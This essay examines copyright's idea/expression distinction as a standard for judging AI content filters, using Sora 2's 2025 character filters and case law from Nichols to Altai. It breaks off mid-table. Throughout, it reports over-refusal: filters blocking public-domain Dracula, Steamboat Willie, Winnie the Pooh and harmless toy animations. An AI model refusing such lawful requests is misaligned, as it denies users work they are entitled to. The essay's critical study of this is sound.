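# Copyright's Idea/Expression Distinction and Over-Refusal in AI Content Filters

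## How filters come to block a theme instead of a work

A content filter is any mechanism that stops or alters a generative AI system's output because the developer has decided that people should not get it. For example, a picture may copy a film studio's character, a text may explain how to make a weapon, or a video may show a real person who never agreed to appear. Many filters also block material that nobody owns and that harms nobody, usually because a name or theme triggers the block regardless of what the system would have produced. A filter that works this way is a *concept-level filter*, and the unneeded blocking that comes with it is *over-refusal*.

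Copyright law has dealt with a similar sorting problem for more than a century. Under its *idea/expression distinction*, an author controls the particular expression in a work, but anyone can use its ideas, facts, methods and themes. People who design or judge filters can borrow much from this distinction, though it applies more easily to filters for cartoon characters than to filters for weapons.

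### The Sora 2 episode

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound from a written description, along with a new app for making the videos (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Reuters (2025) reported the same day that copyright owners would have to opt out if they did not want their work to appear in the app. Company officials said this continued OpenAI's practice for images. Disney had opted out before the launch. However, *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), a post on a Harvard law journal's site, reported that owners could not opt out wholesale and had to send separate requests to block specific characters or flag certain videos. Such requests are easy to turn into a list of names.

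Within days the feed was full of SpongeBob and Pikachu, and the studios objected to the arrangement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* quotes the Motion Picture Association as saying of OpenAI that "it remains their responsibility—not rightsholders'—to prevent infringement". TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reports a letter in which Disney wrote that copyright law did not require it to opt out of anything. Disney and Universal had already sued the image generator Midjourney in June, and in September they and Warner Bros. had sued the Chinese company behind another generator, Hailuo.

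OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course three days after the debut, by Bloomberg Government's count. In *Sora update #1*, he promised rightsholders "more granular control" over what users could do with their characters, including the power to forbid their use altogether. This followed Sora's existing rule for real people, who appeared only if they had opted in. The press took the change as a switch from opt-out to opt-in, which is roughly right, although the post left the details open. Altman expected "some edge cases of generations that get through that shouldn't" and said the system would need some iteration, but he didn't warn that it might also block acceptable videos.

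Those came at once. Users noticed the tightening on Saturday, October 4, and The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists* reported that prompts such as "South Park" now apparently failed. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that, about four days later, a request for Dracula hanging out in Paris returned the error "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content." The app also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. One user on OpenAI's Reddit forum complained that the app was flagging 90 percent of their requests. That is one angry person's estimate, but nearly 300 people had replied in the thread. Plenty of other people's property still got through. 404 Media found the feed full of LEGO figures complaining about the guardrails, and TheWrap noted that Rick and Morty also got past the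 filter.

All three refused characters have versions that anyone in the United States may use. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897. The first Winnie-the-Pooh book, from 1926, entered the US public domain in 2022, and the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* followed in 2024. But each name also covers later works that were still under copyright in October 2025. Universal's film of *Dracula* dates from 1931, and US copyright in a film of that age lasts 95 years, so the film is protected until at least January 1, 2027. Nerdly Pleasures' *Universal Studios' Dracula and Frankenstein's Entry into the Public Domain* (2025) suggests that protection may last longer, because the film may derive from a 1927 stage play as well as from the novel. Bentley University's *Public Domain Day 2026* notes that the original versions of cartoon characters had entered the public domain that January while the later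 versions had not.

Anyone may use the character of Dracula, so a prompt that names him is not itself a reason to refuse. The output may still pose a copyright risk, because a model trained on a century of vampire films could reproduce the count from the 1931 film, and a check that examines only the prompt can't detect that. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the app's checks blocked the Paris video.

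OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of computing power, which Sora used heavily. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on April 26, 2026, and the API, through which other software used the model, was to close on September 24. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring the model back. According to a summary of that report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a film-tools startup whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, but the two sides had not settled terms.

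### What copyright leaves free, and why

Section 102(b) of the U.S. Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. § 102(b), sets out the idea/expression distinction. Copyright in an original work never covers the ideas, concepts, principles or discoveries in it, or the procedures, processes, systems and methods it sets out, and it makes no difference how the work presents them. The rest of the work, excluding facts and stock material, is the *protected expression*. A vampire who travels to a modern city and preys on its people is an idea, while Stoker's sentences were expression, as are the shots, costume and performance in Universal's film. Courts have added doctrines for stock elements that a genre calls for (*scènes à faire*) and for ideas that can be worded in only one or a few ways (*merger*).

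The rule exists partly for a practical reason: authors build on one another's work, and they could hardly do so if the first person to write a vampire novel could stop others from writing about vampires. American courts also give a constitutional reason. Copyright lets one person use the law to stop another from publishing, which the First Amendment seems to forbid, and the Supreme Court has explained three times why it is allowed.

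In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had printed passages from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and argued that their news value excused the copying. The Court disagreed, because the idea/expression distinction already balanced copyright against free speech by leaving the magazine free to report the facts in the book. *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) concerned a statute that lengthened copyright terms by twenty years. The Court described the distinction and *fair use*, which permits some unlicensed uses such as criticism and parody, as copyright's "built-in First Amendment accommodations". In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), it applied the same reasoning to a law that restored copyright in foreign works that Americans had been using freely.

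The party that relied on free speech lost all three cases. The Court could side with the copyright owners because the losing parties could still state the facts, use the ideas and write their own version. A filter that blocks the idea along with the expression removes those options.

Such a filter is not necessarily unconstitutional, because the First Amendment restrains government, and a private company may decline to draw Dracula for any reason it likes. But the cases do supply a standard for judging the filter. A company that cites copyright as its reason for blocking something is relying on a body of law designed to leave most of a work's content free for others to use.

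### Where a system can block

A developer can intervene at five points between a person's request and the finished output, and has very different information at each one.

The simplest filter is a list of names. Software blocks any prompt that contains a name on the list. This takes very little computing power, and staff can add a character minutes after a studio contacts them. But the software checks only spelling. It blocks "Dracula" whether the user wants the novel's count, the film's count, a lecture on Victorian fiction or a cat named Dracula. It also allows prompts that describe the character without naming him.

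A prompt classifier is a trained model that takes the request, with any uploaded picture, and scores how likely it is to break a given policy. The developer picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A classifier can catch misspellings and descriptions, and it can learn that "Dracula costume ideas for a toddler" differs from a request for a film scene. But it has no output to examine, so it predicts from the request what the generator will probably do. If a subject often led to violations in the training examples, innocent requests about it will score high too.

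Developers also train the generating model to refuse by showing it many requests with the responses they want, or by rewarding it for declining the right ones. The model generalizes from this training. A language model trained this way can use more context than a list can, including the whole conversation and any purpose the user has stated. The weakness is that no one writes down the rule the model learns. If most of the training examples that mention a poison call for a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions poison.

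An output check runs after generation, when there is a text, picture or video to inspect. Only at this stage could a system attempt anything like the comparison a court makes. To find infringement, a court looks for *substantial similarity*, a sufficient likeness in protected expression between two works, so it needs both works. An output check has the generated work, but it has the other only if the developer keeps a library of reference works to match against. Many output checks have no such library and instead use a model to judge whether the frame shows a certain character, so the decision again depends on the subject. Even a check with a good library can mistake shared stock material for copying, since a cape and a castle raise the similarity between any two vampire films.

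Finally, a developer can make the model unable to produce something at all, either by leaving material out of the training data or by *concept erasure*, which removes a chosen concept by altering the trained model or its computation during generation. Neither method uses information about the request, because the developer decides what to remove before anyone makes one. If erasure removes Mickey Mouse thoroughly, it also removes the public-domain 1928 version, and parodists and film historians can't generate the character any more than infringers can.

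Sora 2 combined several of these. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document published at launch, describes classifiers that block prompts before a video is generated, and checks that run afterwards on video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. One of the later checks was a "reasoning monitor", a model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to finished videos. The company also adjusted blocklists and classifier thresholds after outside testers tried to get around them.

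Developers have a financial reason to prefer early checks. Blocking a prompt saves the cost of generating the video, whereas blocking an output means paying for a video that nobody will see. That saving matters a lot for a product that needs as much computing power as Sora did. Liability is another reason, because letting an infringing video through is riskier than refusing a lawful request. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, and a studio with a legal department will notice an unauthorized Pikachu. A user who is refused a video of Dracula in Paris has no claim against anyone and will probably just give up. A developer in a hurry, as OpenAI was in the first week of October, therefore has good reasons to use checks that run before any output exists, and those checks can respond only to what the prompt is about.

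### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is an acceptable request or output that a filter blocks, and a *false negative* is a prohibited one that it lets through. In the Sora episode, blocking the public-domain Steamboat Willie was a false positive, at least under copyright law, and allowing Rick and Morty was a false negative. Over-refusal is slightly broader than false positives. It covers any case in which a system declines, blocks or degrades a lawful and harmless request, including when a model replaces "Dracula" with a generic man in a cape without telling the user.

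Whether a block counts as an error depends on the standard. If a company's policy is "no Mickey Mouse in any form", a filter that stops *Steamboat Willie* has worked correctly. The over-refusal comes from the policy, so testing the filter against that policy won't reveal it. This limits what published test results can show. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI reported how often the safeguards stopped unsafe material and how often they let benign material pass in each of six categories. Self-harm had the highest catch rate, 99.7 percent, and the lowest pass rate for benign material, 94.6 percent. For extremism and hate, the rates were 96.8 and 99.1 percent.

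These numbers are useful, but they could not have predicted the October complaints because none of the six categories covered copyright or likeness to existing characters. OpenAI also measured at the output. It ran the test prompts through a version of the model without the usual refusals, then checked whether the safeguards caught the resulting videos. Such a test does not detect errors in which a name list would block a harmless prompt before a video is generated.

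Users can rarely tell which check blocked them. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, on OpenAI's developer forum, GunnarAndRiby described trying to animate pixel art of two stuffed toys, a teddy bear and a rabbit, as the introduction to a homemade game for a child. The Pro version of Sora 2 blocked the video and the Fast version did not. Someone replied that one of the toys might be a copyrighted character, but this was a guess that GunnarAndRiby had no way to test.

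### Three mistakes that need different repairs

Dracula in Paris is a case of treating a free element as though somebody owned it. The same mistake happens with themes, genres and styles, and developers sometimes write it into their policies. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) stated that Sora blocked attempts to make music "that imitates living artists or existing works". Copying an existing song can infringe copyright. Working in a living musician's style generally does not, although imitating a recognizable voice can raise separate questions under laws that protect a person's identity. The fix is better information about what is owned: which version of a character, from which year, and which of its features are original to that version.

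That information would not help a satirist who puts a studio's current character into a sketch mocking the studio. The filter correctly identifies the character as owned but wrongly treats a lawful use of it as unlawful. It would do so every time, even with a flawless database of copyright terms, because whether the use is lawful depends on what the new work does with the character. Licenses pose the same difficulty. *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (超聚焦, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 Disney agreed to let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters, a deal that ended when OpenAI shut the product down. Disney still owned the characters under the agreement, but Sora's users were allowed to use them, and a filter that recorded only ownership would have kept blocking them.

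A system can also treat a harmless theme as dangerous, as when it refuses to help a crime novelist write a poisoning or a teacher prepare a lesson on extremist propaganda. Ownership is not at issue here, but as in the Dracula case, the system blocks a whole subject when the developer meant to block something narrower. Here that is *operational detail*, the specific information that would help someone carry out a harmful act. Copyright offers no ready-made line between the subject and the detail, because Section 102(b) leaves procedures, processes and methods free for all to use, and a filter against poisoning has to withhold those, however they are worded.

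## Separating ideas, stock elements and protected expression in a work

To stop a filter from blocking Dracula, a developer needs to know which parts of a vampire film are under copyright. American courts have a procedure for deciding this, but it is slow and leaves a good deal to judgment. Most of the effort goes into breaking the older work into its parts, which a developer could do once for each work in a reference library, before any user makes a request.

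### Bookkeeping forms and feuding fathers

The procedure goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had published a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled pages with headings to show how to use it. Baker sold account books with substantially the same lines and headings. The Supreme Court decided that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. It did not cover the ruled pages either, because nobody could use the system without pages much like them.

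Under this reasoning, anyone may use a method and copy whatever is necessary to use it. That works well for ledgers, but nothing in a play is necessary in that sense, so courts needed another way to tell a playwright's ideas from their expression. Judge Learned Hand gave the most influential answer in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930).

Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a very successful comedy in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic girl and introduces her to his father as Jewish. Both fathers are religious zealots who disown the couple, then make peace at Christmas over their twin grandchildren. Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* also had a Jewish father, an Irish father and a secret marriage, but religion played no part in it. The film's families are neighbors who detest each other, and the Jewish father comes into a fortune. The families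 reconcile after he learns that the money belongs to the Irishman and walks through the rain to hand it over.

Hand observed that a person can describe any play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of what happens, until perhaps only the title remains. At some point in this series the author's rights stop, because otherwise she could keep others from using her ideas. He found that the two works shared only a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, their children's marriage, grandchildren and a reconciliation. He concluded that this was too general for Nichols to own, even if she had invented all of it and Universal had taken it from her.

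He treated the characters the same way, reasoning that the less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it. The young lovers had no qualities beyond being "loving and fertile", so any playwright could use them. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a writer might infringe by imitating Malvolio closely enough, but not by inventing a vain steward who falls in love with his mistress.

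Nichols had also submitted a chart that matched the characters in the two works by their emotions, such as love, anger and despondency. Hand found it useless because the words were so general. "Love", for example, could describe both the father in her play, who adores his son, and the father in the film, who shows affection for his daughter only once. A classifier that assigns the tags "vampire, castle, seduction" to both a video and a studio's film is making the same kind of comparison, and the match is equally poor evidence that the video copies protected expression.

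Hand wrote of the line between ideas and expression, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," but he thought judges had to draw it anyway.

### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Sixty years later Hand's old court, the Second Circuit, turned his remarks into a series of steps in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Altai had sold a program called OSCAR 3.4, about 30 percent of which was copied from ADAPTER, a component of a Computer Associates product. By the time of the appeal, Altai had stopped contesting the $364,444 it owed for that copying. The remaining dispute was over OSCAR 3.5, a rewrite from which Altai had removed every copied line. Computer Associates argued that the rewrite still had ADAPTER's structure.

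The Second Circuit rejected the easy rule from *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), an earlier decision by another appeals court, because a program consists of many smaller routines, each with its own idea. Under the *Whelan* rule, a program's purpose was its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose was expression. The software in that case had the purpose of managing a dental laboratory efficiently, so its owner's copyright covered nearly everything else in the program. Anyone who sums up a film in one line and treats all the remaining detail as the studio's property is applying the same rule.

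The opinion, available on the reference site Digital Law Online, recommends three steps instead. The first is abstraction, in which the court takes the older program apart and describes it at every level, from single instructions through modules and their functions to the program's overall purpose. For a novel, the levels would run from sentences through scenes, characters and plot to a premise and a theme.

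In filtration, the court goes through each level and removes whatever the author does not own. It removes ideas and any expression that an idea makes unavoidable, which in software can include a structure that programmers would choose simply because it is efficient. It also removes public domain material and elements dictated by outside conditions, such as the computer the program has to run on, the other programs it has to work with, and common programming practices. This may leave a small core of protected expression, or nothing.

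The court considers the newer program only in the last step, comparison, when it checks whether the program's author copied any of that core and how important the copied part was to the older program as a whole. OSCAR 3.5 passed because none of the old code remained, and most of the other similarities were required by the operating system or would have been obvious to any programmer.

An output check that scores only overall similarity skips filtration, the step that would exclude shared stock elements, such as capes and castles, from the score. Verbatim copying is an easier problem because copying a whole passage also copies any expression in it, and a filter can detect this by matching the text directly.

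Even specialists find the procedure hard. Digital Law Online notes that the court did not describe the test in language familiar to the computer scientists who have to help apply it. Five computer scientists, including the trial court's appointed expert in *Altai*, discussed the test's complexity in a court brief. Careful people may also disagree about what to remove, so a developer who dissects a film should record the reason for each decision and let others challenge it.

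### Scenes a story calls for, and wording it cannot avoid

Two of the filtration rules leave details unprotected as well as ideas. One covers scènes à faire, a French theater term for scenes that the audience expects. Judge Leon Yankwich brought the term into American law in *Cain v. Universal Pictures* (1942). The novelist James Cain complained that the film *When Tomorrow Comes* had copied a sequence from his novel *Serenade* in which two people take shelter in a church during a storm. Both versions had a piano, a prayer and the characters' hunger. Yankwich answered that churches have always been places of refuge, and that such details would "force themselves upon the writer" once the couple was inside.

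*Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980) applied the doctrine to a historical setting. A. A. Hoehling had written a book arguing that a crew member sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*, and he sued over a later book and film that used the theory. The Second Circuit held that anyone could use a theory about history. Hoehling also pointed to shared scenes in German beer halls, with "Heil Hitler" greetings and German songs, which the court called "indispensable, or at least standard" in portraying Nazi Germany. The phrase "at least standard" means the doctrine also covers scenes that a story could omit but audiences expect, such as a beer hall scene in a film about an airship.

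Merger is a narrower rule because it applies only when there are very few ways to express an idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the owner of a set of sweepstakes rules sued Procter & Gamble over a nearly identical entry rule in its contest. The First Circuit refused to protect the wording, even if Procter & Gamble had copied it, because the rule was so simple that there were only a few sensible ways to write it. Otherwise, a few people could copyright every workable version and control who could run the contest.

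*Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971) applied similar reasoning to an object. Two companies sold jeweled, bee-shaped pins. A jeweler can arrange stones on a bee in many ways, but the Ninth Circuit found that these pins were no more alike than two jeweled bees had to be. Stopping the second company would have given the first a monopoly on jeweled bees.

Merger will arise when a text filter checks contest rules, dosage instructions or short definitions, which read much the same whoever writes them. It will also arise when users ask an image generator for realistic pictures of ordinary objects and a filter checks the results. In these cases, we should expect a high similarity score even when two people work separately.

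### How far protection reaches

The less protected expression is left after filtration, the closer a copy has to be to infringe. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003), Joshua Ets-Hokin had photographed Skyy's blue vodka bottle for the company, which then used similar pictures by other photographers. The Ninth Circuit had earlier agreed that his photographs were original enough for copyright. But an advertising photograph of a bottle has to show the bottle, usually from the front, on a plain background and in good light. Once the court set those features aside, Ets-Hokin had thin protection, which covers only near-identical copies. The other photographs differed in lighting, angle, shadow and background, so they did not infringe.

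A cartoon or a long novel involves far more free choices than a product photograph, so its protection is usually thick, and a redrawn or reworded version can infringe. A filter that applies one similarity threshold to a whole library will therefore block non-infringing product photographs and let infringing redrawn cartoons through.

Copyright can protect a character apart from any one story. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit ruled on a case against a man who sold replicas of the Batmobile. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) sets out the court's three conditions for protection. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. People must be able to recognize it as the same character whenever it appears, so its traits have to be consistent even if its looks change. It must also be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, which excludes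 stock figures. The court found that the Batmobile qualified. Its shape had changed over the decades, but it was always a crime-fighting car with bat features and many gadgets.

Under these conditions, a filter could block Pikachu but allow a wise old man with a staff. But the conditions also let a court combine a character's traits from many works, which can make the protection very broad. In 1995, a California court ordered Honda to stop showing a car advertisement because its hero resembled James Bond. The hero was a calm, witty, British-looking man in a tuxedo who escaped a grotesque villain with a beautiful woman beside him. Sobel finds the decision unconvincing, and a filter based on it would block a large part of the spy genre.

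### An orphan at a school of magic

Suppose a user asks for a story about an orphan who learns he is a wizard and goes to a school of magic. The obvious earlier work to compare it with is J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table breaks that book down by level, from the most abstract to the most specific.

| Element | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A child discovers a hidden gift | Idea | Countless stories have this theme |
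| An orphan learns he is a wizard and goes to a school of magic | Idea | It is a premise, about as general as Hand's quarreling fathers |
| Unkind guardians, a wise old teacher, a school bully, a dark wizard who killed the parents | Stock element | Readers expect such figures in orphan stories, school stories and fantasy |
| Wands, robes, potion lessons, a castle with secret passages | Stock element | These details follow from putting wizards in a boarding school |
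| Harry himself, with his round glasses, his lightning-shaped scar and the history behind it | Expression | He is distinctive, and his traits stay consistent across the series |
| Letters that multiply until a giant delivers one by hand, then a goblin bank, a train from a hidden platform, and a talking hat that assigns pupils to houses | Expression | The premise does not require these incidents or this order |
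| Rowling's sentences | Expression | This is the text itself |

The top and bottom rows of the table are easy to classify, but the middle ones are open to argument. An enchanted object that sorts pupils is close to an idea, whereas a patched old hat that sings about four particular houses is not. The table omits names because the Copyright Office does not register names or titles. Copyright therefore does not protect "Hogwarts" alone, although trademark law may restrict some uses of it. A filter that checks for listed names is using unprotected words as a rough sign of protected expression.

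The estate of Adrian Jacobs claimed that Rowling had copied his book about Willy the Wizard in *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. In both books a wizard enters a magical contest, works out his task in a bathroom and has to rescue hostages. A federal court in New York dismissed the claim in 2011, because at that level of detail the books shared only ideas and stock material, and they read quite differently.

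A model could produce two stories. In one, a girl in Lagos finds that her late mother's radio answers questions, and a school for radio magicians sends a bus for her. This story shares only the upper rows with Rowling's book, and a filter should pass it. In the other, a boy named Barry sleeps in a pantry and has a comet-shaped scar from the spell that killed his parents. Hundreds of letters arrive for him until a giant brings one in person, and the bank, the train and the hat follow in that order. No sentence matches Rowling's text, and a determined lawyer could argue that each element is free to use, since many fictional heroes have scars and many children's books have trains.

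The second story could still infringe. As Sobel points out, courts accept that a combination of individually unprotected elements can be protected expression. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim to proceed in *Metcalf v. Bochco* (2002), which concerned a television drama set in an inner-city hospital. The two works shared many general elements, such as a young surgeon torn between the neighborhood and a better-paid job, and these formed the same pattern in both. In a case about a pop song, the same court upheld a verdict based on a combination of five unprotected musical elements. But in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a case about glass sculptures of jellyfish, it required the elements to be numerous enough, and their arrangement original enough, to amount to authorship, so an orphan, a wand and a castle would not be enough.

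A filter built on these cases would look for many specific elements occurring together in much the same arrangement, and would never block a story just for containing a scar or a train. It would therefore have to examine the finished story. There is some evidence that the theme of a request is a poor guide to whether the output will copy. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (Lemley, 2024) describes tests on ChatGPT from a study Lemley wrote with Peter Henderson and others. A general request for a story about children at a wizarding school produced little that resembled Rowling's book. A request for a story on the same theme, with the book's first paragraph pasted in as the opening, produced several pages of the book almost word for word.

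### Requests "in the style of" somebody

Style is the hardest thing to place in such a table because the word can mean a genre, one artist's habits or the look of a single picture. A filter that blocks the phrase "in the style of" treats all three alike.

The doctrine of scènes à faire could settle more of these requests than its usual minor role suggests. Yankwich distrusted Hand's levels of abstraction because a clever person can make almost any two stories match by describing them vaguely enough. He preferred to start from a situation and work out what would naturally follow. A court did this in *Reyher v. Children's Television Workshop* (1976), reasoning that a story about a lost child will probably end in a reunion with the parents. Judges often conflate the doctrine with merger, which makes a detail seem free to use only if the author had no alternative. The law professor Leslie Kurtz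 has argued that a detail is free to use if no other choice would satisfy the audience equally well.

There is also a dispute over how to prove that an element is stock. The copyright lawyer Robert Clarida treats scènes à faire as largely a matter of counting how many works of a type contain the element. Counting appeals to engineers, and automated versions of it exist. But an element can be obvious without being common. If only two films had ever been set in a hotel on Mars, both would still have an airlock, and a filter that allows only frequent elements could block the second film. Yankwich's approach relies instead on a judge's sense of what audiences expect, which can be wrong. He used it in 1959 to reject Ray Bradbury's claim that a television network had copied *Fahrenheit 451*, and the appeals court reversed him.

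Under the doctrine, "in the style of film noir" is a request for stock elements, and no filter should block it. When a user names an artist, much of the output will also consist of conventions the artist shares with a genre. The filter should discount those conventions before comparing the output with the artist's work.

Lemley doubts that the older tests can work for generative AI in their present form. Copyright rewards expression because expression used to be the hard part. Now a person can type an idea and have the model produce the expression, so the person contributes mostly ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Similarity also becomes weaker evidence of copying. Two strangers who each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach may get similar pictures, although neither has seen the other's. Lemley would have courts give more weight to whether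 the defendant had access to the plaintiff's prompt, and less to how alike the results look.

Lemley mainly discusses disputes over who owns AI output. He expects outputs that resemble a particular existing work to be rare, but the first week of Sora 2 suggests that outputs showing famous characters are common. He discloses that he has represented Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in copyright suits. Independent creation is also a weaker defense for a model than for the two strangers, because the older work may have been in its training data. But his penguin example is still useful to anyone tuning a style filter. Every impressionist picture will resemble other impressionist pictures, so a high similarity score against an artist's general output proves little. The filter needs a match with the protected parts of a particular work. If that work is itself AI-generated, it has thin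 protection at best under Lemley's reasoning, and the filter should stop only near-identical copies.

Sobel argues that the slogan "nobody can copyright a style" misdescribes American law. He defines style as the combined effect of many expressive choices, and the rule about combinations applies to those choices as it does to plot elements. His main example is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg's famous *New Yorker* cover showed a large Manhattan, with the rest of the world reduced to a strip beyond the Hudson. Columbia's film poster showed Manhattan from the other side, with different landmarks, but in the same sketchy manner and with similar lettering. The court found infringement and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'".

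The case is weaker support than it first appears because the poster also took the bird's-eye view across the city to a distant horizon, and some of its buildings could have passed for Steinberg's. Courts have been less receptive to claims based only on similar style. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), an artist known for bright overlapping shapes sued over advertisements with a similar look. The judge dismissed the claim because the artist had to show similarity to a particular work, not to several of her works taken together. Sobel replies that courts do combine works when they protect characters, and that no appeals court has endorsed the *Hayuk* approach in a binding opinion.

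He also identifies a weakness in the procedure itself. Under the leading American tests, experts or judges analyze the parts of a work, and an ordinary audience then responds to the whole. Judges say they find it much harder to divide a picture into elements than to divide a plot. Filtration can also remove a picture's style, because watercolor, a high viewpoint and shaky lines are each free to use, even if an artist has combined them into something distinctive. A developer who adapts *Altai* for images should therefore check combinations before discarding the parts.

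If Sobel is right, a developer can't safely allow every style request, but that doesn't mean it should block them all. A prompt for "a cat in the style of Saul Steinberg" may produce an unremarkable ink drawing of a cat, while "Manhattan in the style of Saul Steinberg" may produce something close to the magazine cover. Because both prompts use the same style phrase, the filter has to evaluate the image.

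Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, agrees that AI imitation can hurt artists but argues against using copyright to stop it. If copyright covered style, it would bind human artists as well as machines, and artists have always learned by imitation. She also thinks Sobel stretches the character cases too far, because courts developed those rules for a special problem. She borrows instead from unfair competition law, which in some American states lets a business sue a rival that takes the fruits of its investment at little or no cost and harms it by doing so. Artists could not simply bring such claims today, because Australian courts have rejected the general action and US federal copyright law overrides most overlapping state claims. Foong therefore proposes new regulation, limited to generative AI tools offered to the public, which could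 require compensation as well as prompt filters that block requests for work in the style of named creators.

This is the best justification for a name-based style filter, but it covers only creators who have built up a substantial body of work and a reputation that others could exploit. It does not support blocking "anime" or "impressionism". Foong also wants lawmakers to weigh the harm to innovation before they require any filter. She concedes that a test based on recognition would favor famous creators. The style of Hayao Miyazaki's Studio Ghibli films, which inspired a wave of ChatGPT imitations in 2025, would probably qualify, while other anime styles would not.

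A developer can voluntarily adopt such a list as a policy about reputation. The refusal message should then give reputation as the reason, because it would usually be false to tell the user that the request infringes copyright. The developer's testers also need to know the real reason so that they look for the errors that matter under such a policy, such as refusing a painter who asks for work in her own style.

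## Measuring how common an element is

Robert Clarida proposes proving that an element is stock by counting the works that contain it, which takes a great deal of reading. Training a generative model already does a version of this counting, because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever occurred often in its data. Researchers have therefore tried to use such models to measure how generic or original a piece of expression is. A filter could use that measurement to discount stock material before comparing two works.

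### Frequency as a sign of stock material

*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) suggests ranking expressive elements by how readily a model produces them, and giving courts the ranking as evidence. The ranking is relevant because a model more readily reproduces combinations of features that appear often in its training data, and copyright gives less protection to combinations that many works share.

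Their demonstrations used models that are now several generations old. They trained a Stable Diffusion image model only on pictures of two or ten circles. It learned to draw other numbers of circles, but still drew two or ten most often. They also erased parts of pictures and had the public version of Stable Diffusion fill the gaps. It filled the space left by a dog on a bench with more of the bench. It replaced the apple in front of the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man* with a face, and usually did so even when the prompt included the painting's title.

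For text, they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, idioms without their last word. After "put words in someone's", the model gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", the most probable word was "yourself", at 0.37, rather than "ear".

The bench and the face fit the theory, since nobody owns an empty bench and Magritte's apple was an unusual choice. The second idiom, "play it by ear", doesn't fit. It is as much a cliché as the first, but a score based on GPT-2's predictions would rate its ending as original, so the score partly reflects how well a particular model learned its data.

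Hacohen and colleagues accept that the data has to reflect the culture it represents, so developers might have to remove duplicates and pirated copies and update the collection as tastes change. The researchers also oppose blocking every output above a fixed originality score. They argue that output filters turn a flexible legal standard into a rigid rule, which leads to systematic over- or under-enforcement.

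*Copyright Regenerated* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2024) proposed a way to score the originality of a whole picture. An image generator normally turns words into a picture, and textual inversion does the reverse. It searches for strings of numbers that act as words and make the generator reproduce a given picture. The more of these invented words a picture needs, the higher its originality score. The reasoning is by analogy with people, who find it easier to imagine a cat than an armadillo because they know cats better.

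A generator trained on thousands of copies of the *Mona Lisa* may need very little prompting to reproduce it, so a distinctive portrait could score as unoriginal because it is famous. Every method that relies on frequency has some form of this problem.

### Keeping the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, developed a method that an image generator can run by itself. They define a work's originality as its average distance from other works of the same kind:

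$$\text{Originality}(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,d(c,y)\,]$$

Here *c* is the work, and *x* is a description that sets the comparison group, such as "a mouse". *P* is the distribution of works that fit the description, *y* is a work sampled from *P*, and *d* is a measure of distance. Mickey Mouse is far from most pictures of mice, so he scores high.

Nobody has the full distribution of mouse pictures, so Chiba-Okabe and Su draw samples from an image generator and average over them. To measure distance, they use a recognition model such as CLIP, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar pictures getting similar embeddings. The distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction.

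The score depends heavily on the description. Mario is unusual among "mustachioed characters" but much less so among plump, mustachioed characters in a red hat, red shirt and blue overalls. Chiba-Okabe and Su found this pattern when they scored pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh against increasingly detailed descriptions. Choosing the description is like choosing one of Learned Hand's levels of abstraction, and the formula, like Hand's test, doesn't determine which one to use.

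To make a generator's output more generic, the system produces several pictures from one prompt, scores each by its average distance from the others, and shows the user only the lowest-scoring one. For picture *i* out of *n*, the score is:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose the prompt is "a mustachioed character" and the system makes four pictures. Pictures A, B and C show different men with mustaches, and D happens to look like Mario.

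| Picture | Distances from the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|
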